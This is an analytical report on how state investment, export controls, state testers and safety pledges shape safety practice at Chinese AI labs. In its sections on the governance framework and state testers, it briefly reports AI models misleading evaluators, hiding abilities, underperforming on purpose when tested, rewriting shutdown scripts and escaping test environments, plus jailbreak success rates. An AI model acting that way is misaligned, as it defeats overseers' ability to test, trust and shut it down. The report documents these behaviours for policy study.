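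Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that American chip controls leave labs short of computing power, so they test less thoroughly. Anyone who wants more chips benefits from this argument, but it is probably partly true, since chips running tests can't be used for training or for serving paying customers. However, testing a finished model normally takes far less computing power than training it, and writing up the results takes almost none. DeepSeek also has enough computing power to run millions of practice environments a day to train its models. A chip shortage might explain why a lab runs few tests, but it does little to justify publishing no results.

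Founders' views could explain a lot at DeepSeek, where Liang controls nearly all the votes. But these views are hard to study because outsiders mostly learn what a founder believes from what the lab does. Saying that DeepSeek publishes weights because Liang likes open weights explains little unless Liang said so first, as Liang did at an investor meeting in 2026.

The simplest explanation, from Graylin and colleagues, is that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as compliance. In their account, developers follow the government's rules, already find them burdensome, and give loss of control almost no priority. If that is right, a new shareholder should change nothing unless it adds a rule of its own. This explains the low grades across the industry well, but it fits Zhipu's delay and DeepSeek's paid test less well, because no published Chinese rule required either.

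Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the same report, was more impressed and thought that China's safety community had developed a great deal in a year. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the first account concerns the companies that decide when to release a model.

### What the state can do without owning shares

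Chinese regulators have several ways to influence a lab that has no state shareholder at all.

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out tests for this in a technical document issued in February 2024. Companies should check the model's answers to at least 1,000 sampled questions by hand, and at least 90 percent should be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

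These tests deal largely with content security. They also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover model weights that a lab releases online for others to run.

On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require companies to set up AI ethics committees, so a new committee at a lab is weak evidence that its investors asked for one. The committees review projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). State-backed institutes still have to write standards for these reviews, so the committees could turn out to seriously constrain projects or be a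 formality.

The state can also restrict people's travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been barred from travelling freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. DeepSeek had no state investor at the time and did not get one until more than a year later.

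Officials may even decide who can invest. RANE, a political risk analysis company, summarised a July 2026 Reuters report that officials had discussed limits on AI start-ups' funding as well as on model exports. If such limits took effect, state control would be changing who owns the start-ups, rather than resulting from ownership.

Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps China's most capable tester, can legally demand access to a company's model before release. It is also unclear how much officials want such a power. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. By September 2026, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, so official thinking may be changing. Any such change would affect all the labs at once,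 which makes it harder to isolate the effect of state shareholders.

### What the 2026 export controls require

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The binding text is the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Public comment closed on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December.

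So far, companies' only new duty is to register before exporting a technology on the draft list, a requirement since October 16. The registration covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The announcement does not list safety test results among the main items.

A company also has to register if a listed technology comes under foreign ownership or control. A sale like Manus's to Meta could therefore trigger the rule if the company's technology were on the list.

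*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the draft's criteria for large models, citing a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. A model qualifies if it took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

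A lab's obligations for a restricted model depend on how foreign users get access to it. The table is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters about how the final rules would work.

| What the lab does | Treatment under the planned rules |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
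| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model locally for a foreign customer | Covered |
| Publishes new weights | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Continues to share technology that is already public | Not covered |

For open weights, this is much milder than Fedasiuk's forecast. The ministry says companies that publish AI technology openly will be able to go ahead more or less as soon as they file. Kimi K3's weights came out in July, so they should be exempt as public technology. So should GLM-5.3's, which anyone could download by late October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

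The draft also helps explain why lab leaders said in July that they felt no pressure to close their models, even as newspapers reported that Beijing was considering restrictions. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the labs had not yet been told, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The draft best fits the last explanation. The ministry also says it consulted the main companies beforehand.

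Beijing could tighten the rules later. Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the government is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Officials could grant licences automatically this year and start reviewing them next year. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt a tiered system, which would presumably put stricter conditions on some open models.

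The draft's strictest safety provisions concern hacking. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find security flaws. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a planned export is on the list. A lab about to publish a model that is excellent at hacking therefore has a legal reason to weaken that ability, whoever its shareholders are.

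That could help to explain Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced eight days after the draft. Eight days is too short to remove data and retrain a model of that size, so the draft itself cannot have been the cause, but officials' discussions with AI companies from the summer onwards could have been.

The little evidence on how officials apply the rules does not suggest that they favour state-backed labs. Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". DeepSeek has a national fund among its shareholders, while MiniMax has no known state stake of any size. Neither company immediately confirmed the report to Reuters. The word "rights" implies that registration is an approval, but under the announcement companies only have to file information.

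Safety was probably not the ministries' main motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the controls as part of the contest with Washington, though the ministry says they target no particular country. The ministry mentions keeping AI under human control, but the draft also covers chip design, links between computers in large clusters, and methods for making solar cells, which looks more like an effort to protect valuable know-how.

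### What a fair test would need

A fair test would need many more companies than five, and a record with one entry for each model they release. Each entry would include:

- the state's look-through share and votes on the release date, taken from dated company registers
- any listing or redemption deadline in the investors' contracts
- the dates of the launch, the weights and the first published safety results
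- the model's capabilities, since a weak model gives a lab less reason to delay
- the lab's foreign revenue, its listing status and the rules in force at the time

SemiAnalysis has already gathered part of this for 857 releases. In its data, the five start-ups published safety results for about 6 percent of their releases. If state money doubled that to 12 percent, researchers would need about 350 releases from before the investment and 350 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with the usual one-in-twenty limit on false alarms. The five start-ups have made 317 releases in total. Even 700 might not be enough, because models from the same lab tend to resemble each other.

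Researchers would also have to separate the effect of state money from everything else that changed. The usual method is to compare the change at labs that took state money with the change at similar labs that did not. In a hypothetical case, the share of models with published results rises from 10 to 30 percent at state-backed labs and from 10 to 25 percent at the others. Since the other labs improved by 15 points without state money, the better estimate of its effect is 5 points, rather than the 20 points that a before-and-after comparison of state-backed labs alone would give.

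This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful in China. Graylin and colleagues report that companies with plans to expand abroad often resist state shareholders, because a state stake can be a liability in foreign markets. Labs without state money would then tend to have more foreign customers, and so more reason to publish tests. As a result, state money would appear to reduce disclosure even if it had no effect.

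The rules of particular funds might provide a cleaner comparison. The national venture capital guidance fund favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan. If its managers apply that limit strictly, researchers could compare AI firms just below it with firms just above it, which should differ mainly in their access to the fund's money. The firms would be small and have no frontier models, so the result might not hold for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

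The best evidence on the five labs will come from the first models they plan and train entirely under their new shareholders. At DeepSeek, it would help to know whether the next outside test is published before the weights, who asked for it, and whether Liang was already planning the test before June 2026.

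## Checking what state money pays for in safety research and testing

Even if its investment contracts leave out safety, the Chinese government pays for safety work elsewhere. Public laboratories, universities and a ministry's research academy study the dangers of advanced models, and some of them test models from the leading labs. This work could improve a lab's safety practice whoever owns the lab, for example by giving it better tests to copy or by finding a problem it missed. It can affect a model's release only if the testers see the model early enough and the lab has some reason to act on their findings.

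### The state's laboratories and testers

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has written a framework for managing severe risks and tested models against it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also state-backed, has evaluated models too but is better known for bringing researchers together. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and anonymises most of the results.

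These three and Tsinghua University are members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, whereas those institutes began as new government bodies that test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China abroad and does no testing itself. Several groups had seemed to want the role of national institute, and forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between them.

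Later in 2025 the association still had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although an official from the national planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it.

| Body | Who backs it | Safety work | Power over a lab's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Risk framework, model evaluations, research papers | None known |
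| BAAI | The state | Conferences, some evaluations | None known |
| CAICT | The industry ministry, its parent | Benchmarks, tests, certificates | None known; companies register by choice |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Its members, with government support | International representation, advice to government | None known |

No public figure shows how much any of the four spends on safety.

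These testers have few legal requirements to enforce. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, explains that the rules for frontier models do not require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend extremely risky AI projects. The proposal suggests that current law does not provide that authority. Officials could probably stop a release anyway, given their intervention in the Manus sale, but a worried tester would first have to persuade them.

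Standards may eventually give the testers more influence. In March 2026 TC260, the national standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became its chair, and CAICT's Wei Kai became one of its five leaders. At the first meeting Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive, according to AI Safety in China. Days later TC260 published more immediate priorities, including agents, guardrails and personal data protection.

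### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It breaks each danger into three parts: where someone uses the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work may pose little danger inside a vetted hospital, but if its weights are online, someone who wants to grow a pathogen can use the same ability. The framework should therefore assess an open-weight model more strictly than a closed one with the same skills.

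The laboratory applied the method to seven areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025): cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. Results fall into green, yellow and red zones, and a red result is supposed to halt development or deployment. No model reached red. All stayed green for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models reached yellow for deception or self-replication.

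Those results are old for this field and came thirteen months before Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), made the hacking scenarios more complex and examined how agents can drift into bad behaviour as they add to their own memory and tools. It also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks. But the five areas it covers do not include biological or chemical risks, so anyone worried about pathogens has to use the 2025 results or look elsewhere.

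The laboratory's methods are close to foreign practice. It used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software, which should make its work easier for outsiders to check. AI Frontiers describes the framework and evaluations as a significant step, but rates Chinese work of this kind as far less mature than British or American work.

The laboratory also worked with two partner institutions to build PACEbench, which tests how well models can hack under more realistic conditions. Earlier tests often gave a model one machine with one known flaw. PACEbench adds networks where the model must first find the weak machine, attacks that chain several flaws, and working defences. AI Safety in China reports that the seven models tested completed some of the simple tasks, did much worse on the networks, and never got past the defences. A lab could run PACEbench before a launch but is not obliged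 to, and a lab that has not adopted the framework can also ignore a red result.

Beijing has its own municipal body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers from the institute and the academy produced another set of tests for frontier risks, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. The state therefore pays for a fair number of tests, but it has not required labs to use them.

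### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

The closest thing to a state inspection of the leading labs' products is a set of risk ratings that CAICT released in July 2025. The ratings covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

| Risk class | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The full results followed in November. CAICT tested how well the models wrote a program from a description, rewrote an existing program, and explained a program. It looked for ordinary faults, such as code that doesn't work, and for misuse, such as writing malware.

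The models did poorly on misuse tests. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

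CAICT's overall classes are harder to use. The test's design suggests that they combine faults with misuse. If so, an error-prone model that refuses to write malware could get the same rating as a capable one that agrees. Averages across 15 models also don't show which lab did badly.

The totals imply that at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium or high risk, because only four models overall scored better than medium. They don't establish a minimum for Zhipu or DeepSeek, since all of Zhipu's models, or both of DeepSeek's, could have been among those four.

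Other CAICT findings have the same weakness. ChinAI quotes one about an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent under attack. Without a starting rate, that could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent, or from 30 percent to 90 percent. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found sensitive material in 6 percent of the model's reasoning and classed this as a content security risk.

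### The wider benchmark of 2026

CAICT's published tests in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding models. On February 10, 2026, it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also covers agents and uses in industries such as energy and finance.

The plan is much broader than the testing so far. AI Safety in China reports that the first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and CAICT had not said when it would test the rest. Until CAICT, the ministry's think tank, publishes a result on loss of control, the benchmark is better evidence of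 what CAICT thinks it should measure than of how any model behaves.

CAICT's November 2025 report gives some idea of its priorities. According to the report, foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. The report leaves out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers.

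Sample questions sold as a supplement to the national safety standard show what compliance can mean. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), they test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism. Money budgeted for AI *anquan* may therefore pay for questions like these.

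### Research output and the missing budgets

In its *State of AI Safety in China* report, Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI announced the report in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, on July 14, 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main numbers.

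The 58 percent increase over ten months can mislead because it compares single months, and researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. A longer comparison is more reliable. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the spring 2024 edition, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. Unless Concordia has widened its definition, output has nearly quadrupled in two years. Chinese AI research overall has probably grown too, so safety's share of it may have risen much less.

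The state probably pays for most AI safety research in China. Of the 28 key research groups Concordia identified, 20 are at universities, and China's leading universities are public. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. This is an inference from where the researchers work, and some of them may have company grants.

Private money for independent researchers seems to be scarce. Nick Corvino, who wrote a essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that EconoTimes cites, says such researchers have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research of all kinds in 2023, but the published figures do not show how much went to AI safety. Chinese law requires foreign charities to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. So a Chinese safety group cannot easily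 replace state money with foreign money, even if a foreign donor is willing.

The labs themselves may employ few people on these problems. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each main Chinese AI company has five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run an independent safety group and were asking for donations, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach courses that lab employees attend. Even at ten each, the nine developers covered here would have 90 people in total, fewer than the 28 research groups would have with four members each.

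If the estimate is roughly right, most of China's frontier safety researchers work outside the companies that decide when to release a model. A university group can publish a better way to detect deception, and DeepSeek can launch a model without using it. CMLKevin and Sun say that project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities and consider delays to development too costly. More university papers would not change those priorities.

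State spending on safety research and testing can't be soundly compared with the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan. There is no total for the safety spending, and the fund's money is capital that it will invest over several years and aims to recover, while research grants are not repaid. Working out what fraction of its AI money China spends on safety would require annual budgets for both AI and safety, with content security left out of the safety figure.

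### What a state tester can say about a state-backed lab

The ministry that oversees CAICT also helped set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which owns part of DeepSeek. If CAICT publicly named a DeepSeek model as dangerous, it could reduce the value of an investment its own ministry had promoted.

That conflict cannot explain the anonymous results of 2025, because the fund bought into DeepSeek a year later and CAICT was already in the habit of leaving out names. A simpler explanation is that CAICT needs companies to cooperate. It recruits them with the help of an industry alliance, and a company that expects public embarrassment can decline to take part. Companies also help write the national standards. China Media Project found that ten of the 17 companies that signed an industry safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to those standards. Some involvement is sensible because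 companies know the technology, but it gives them a chance to keep out a test they expect to fail.

State testers can still publish unfavorable results. CAICT rated two models high risk and reported how easily non-experts got attack code. So far, though, testers have mostly published the worst results as averages or without naming the model, which makes them far less useful to a bank choosing one.

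Voluntary registration creates a separate problem, because it can make the industry look safer than it is if careless labs stay out. In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Suppose the models of five careful labs pass 90 percent of the tests and those of five careless labs pass 40 percent. The average pass rate would be 65 percent if all ten labs registered, but 90 percent if only the careful ones did, with no change in any model.

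State investment could influence which labs seek a ministry-linked certificate. A lab that wants government customers or more public money has an extra reason to get one, while a lab that sells mainly abroad may not bother. State-backed labs might then hold most of the certificates even if their models were no safer than anyone else's. A certificate therefore shows that a lab took part and met the test's requirements, and a missing certificate is very weak evidence of danger.

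### Whether state testers see more than outsiders

The best argument for a state tester is that a lab might show a ministry's academy things it would never give to a foreign institute or a journalist, such as an unreleased model, a version without guardrails or a record of accidents. On this view, the benefits of anonymity outweigh its drawbacks, because a lab that trusts the tester to keep quiet will reveal more and can fix a flaw before criminals hear about it. CAICT does some work of this kind. It and two universities disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, together with a patch.

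The published tests give no evidence that the testers had special access to the five labs. All 15 models in the 2025 coding test were open source, so anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded and attacked them. Because the models were already public, the test probably came too late to affect their release, but it could help people decide whether to keep using them.

Outsiders without state backing have also worked with the labs. DeepSeek paid Concordia to test V4 Pro, and Concordia named the model when it reported the failures. CAICT has usually told the public less than that about a particular company's model. Three people from Zhipu also worked with five from Concordia on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open weights.

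Private access may still exist, since a confidential test would leave little trace. A test result from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory dated before a model's launch would be good evidence of it, and so would a lab's statement that it made a change at either institution's request.

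## Judging whether a lab can make and keep a safety commitment

China's state testers cannot make a lab act on a bad result, so much depends on what the lab has promised and whether it keeps the promise. A pledge can be judged by whether it is specific, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the lab has the power to carry it out. "We take safety seriously" fails because it doesn't commit the lab to any action. "We will publish hacking test results on the day we release the weights" names an action and a date, anyone can check it, and the lab needs nobody's permission. A promise to slow down if every rival does the same is just as clear, but no lab can carry it out unless its rivals also slow down.

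### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of danger the company would find intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model below those thresholds.

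Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand without success. AI Frontiers later referred to several Chinese signatories, so others seem to have joined after the summit. MiniMax was probably one of them, but this should be checked against the British government's list.

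Few promises are easier to check than one to publish a document by a certain date, and Zhipu missed its deadline. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu when it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu employees have co-written a general guide to the risks of open weights, but it doesn't cover what Zhipu itself will do.

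Because the framework is missing, outsiders also cannot check the promise not to release a dangerous model. Zhipu thought GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify a two-week delay. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model came close to the level at which Zhipu would have refused to release it.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry consortium guided by the industry ministry. Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax signed, as did Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list. The English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", so a search for their usual names could miss them.

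China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed, making the same safety promises as DeepSeek. Both state-linked groups now have money in DeepSeek and could reasonably ask whether it is keeping those promises, although they have no votes they could use to insist.

Singer found that the Chinese and Seoul commitments were similar and sometimes used identical language. The Chinese commitments cover data security more fully and, unlike the Seoul text, mention open-source models. But they include no thresholds and no promise to stop. Singer suggests that officials may have thought these too restrictive when they wanted to show that the government was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

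| Promise | Is it specific? | Can outsiders check it? | Can the lab keep it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul: don't develop or release a model that exceeds the thresholds | Only after the lab sets thresholds | Partly, through outside tests | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| China: appoint a leader and a team for AI safety | Mostly | Only if the lab names them | Yes |
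| China: test models before releasing or updating them | Partly; no pass mark | Only if the lab publishes results | Yes |
| China: take "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects | No | No | Mostly before release |
| China: tell the public about potential risks | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The testing promise is weaker than it first appears because a lab could thoroughly test everything it prioritizes for large models without checking whether a model helps people make pathogens. Those priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Frontier dangers come up mostly in the research promise, where the companies commit to studying "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots and sharing what they find.

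DeepSeek released R1 a month after signing the pledge. It had promised to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means, yet it published no safety results for R1 until September 2025. This looks like a breach, though DeepSeek could probably argue that a general warning in its terms of service was enough. The pledge also required companies to test models before launch but not to publish the results, so DeepSeek may have tested R1 without reporting it. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis's low count of published results doesn't show that labs broke the promise to test.

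Singer still sees reason to take the pledge seriously, because the industry ministry backs it and an earlier pledge from the same alliance, based on work in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that signed in 2024 may therefore have been agreeing to an early version of future regulations. If so, the pledge's loose wording matters less than the rules officials later replace it with.

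### The 2025 version and the promises of 2026

Companies repeated the commitments at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it.

DeepSeek hasn't explained its absence from the pledge. It may have objected to the wording or not bothered to sign. Its absence had no visible consequences, since the national AI fund invested in the company less than a year later. If the state's investors had treated the pledge as a condition of funding, that investment would have been an obvious occasion to enforce it.

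Whether a lab signed a pledge is also a poor predictor of what it did next. DeepSeek skipped the 2025 pledge and then paid Concordia to test V4 Pro. Moonshot was not among the 17 companies that signed in 2024, but it removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu signed in both Seoul and Beijing but has still not published the framework it promised.

The more useful promises of 2026 came from individual companies. Zhipu committed to delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and it kept that commitment, which was small but specific, easy to check and entirely within the company's power. Moonshot's promise not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability is harder to check, because an outsider would have to test Kimi against the world's best models, including some that American companies have not released.

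### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Labs could promise to follow the government's own AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee, published the first version on September 9, 2024, and AI Safety in China noted at the time that it included frontier risks. The second version, in 2025, sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

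TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduces it as a government document. The framework is much blunter about deception than the company pledges. It lists models that mislead their evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It also cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems.

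Two months later, Concordia tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found the first of these behaviours, so at least one leading Chinese model does something the government's own framework describes as a danger.

On loss of control, TC260 warns in the framework's preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and questions whether people will still be able to predict and steer it. One of the framework's five governing principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. The framework also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests that TC260 doesn't think such rules exist yet.

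The framework calls innovation the "first priority", but the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight and calls preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Quoting only the "first priority" phrase makes safety sound secondary. The drafters seem to have avoided choosing between innovation and safety, so a lab that wants to launch and an official who wants to stop it could both quote the sentence.

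The list of risks is also broad enough to include foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software, so a state fund could claim to support the framework by paying a lab to switch to Chinese chips. TC260 points out that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them.

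No lab has to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as "not a binding regulatory document" and thought it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Version 3.0 comes from the same committee, and its preface refers to building consensus on good practice, which does not suggest a legal duty. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator now prefers these annual updates to new binding laws, and uses TC260 to keep its influence.

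A fund and a lab could make parts of the framework binding by contract. For example, the lab could promise the fund that it will follow the framework's guidelines for developing models, which the state doesn't require it to do. The contract would still have to specify which tests the lab must run and what result counts as a failure.

### Scientists' worries and officials' worries

Whether a state fund would ask for such a clause depends partly on what officials think is dangerous. SemiAnalysis read 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials and found that technical scientists discussed frontier risk in 86 percent of their texts, while officials did so in 23 percent of theirs.

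These percentages measure how often people raised the subject, so a text that dismissed the danger could count as much as one that urged action. Officials also write about industry, schools and jobs, where a mention of rogue AI would be out of place. With 102 texts divided among several groups, the officials' 23 percent may come from only a few documents. Still, the gap is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

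Officials' views matter more to a lab that depends on state money because officials decide whether it gets more funding. Suppose a founder asks a city fund to accept a four-month delay because a model has learned to copy itself to other machines. A scientist at Tsinghua might agree at once, but the fund's manager has to explain the delay to a district official who has a growth target to meet and may never have read about this danger. A delay over the risk of cyberattacks would be much easier to explain, since officials are more likely to have heard of them.

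China's top leaders are paying more attention to AI risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI is an American institute that campaigns to stop the development of superhuman AI, and it chose quotations that show China as willing to cooperate.

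The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* were more guarded. Rebecca Arcesati thought this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but was not sure whether China's leaders worry about the same thing as foreign safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu saw a small but real shift, and suggested that officials had treated the danger as distant while Chinese models lagged behind. Kendra Schaefer expected stricter rules and more testing before release.

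A fund manager can now cite a speech by Xi and version 3.0 of the framework to justify a safety condition in official language, which was much harder in 2024. That might be the most practical effect of the two texts on a state-backed lab.

### How a state investor could change a promise

A state investor could stop a lab from letting foreigners check its promises. A close precedent comes from accounting. American regulators spent years demanding to inspect the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York, and the Chinese government refused, citing secrecy and security. In August 2022, two weeks before the governments reached a deal, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York exchange, while Alibaba, a private company, stayed.

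The five companies cited costs and low trading volumes, so the audit dispute may not have been the reason. One of them, China Life, has since invested in StepFun and has links to an investor in DeepSeek. An evaluator could reasonably ask both labs whether any investor must approve a foreign audit.

Foreign testers don't need permission to examine published weights or to test a model through an ordinary paid account. An investor's objection would matter for unreleased models, training records, and accident reports, which only the lab can provide. These would be the best evidence of whether a lab had kept a promise to test before release.

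State backing could also make a safety promise more credible. A founder who controls all the votes can abandon a safety policy at will, but if a ministry has endorsed the policy, the founder risks losing its goodwill, and with it future money and contracts. This works only while the ministry wants the promise kept. If officials decide that the country needs a new model by October, the founder may have to break the promise to keep their goodwill. DeepSeek's experience in 2025 suggests that, so far, officials have not punished labs for abandoning safety commitments.

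Finally, a lab might need an investor's consent to pause. No state investor in the five labs is known to have that right, but a redemption clause could restrict a pause even if it doesn't mention one. Anyone assessing a lab's promise to pause should therefore ask what the lab would owe, and to whom, if it kept the promise.

### When governments speak for the labs

Labs can't make some promises at all, because only governments can. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would need China's cooperation. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, Lian Jye Su, told The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" and saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability". China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China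 Having an AI Safety Debate?*

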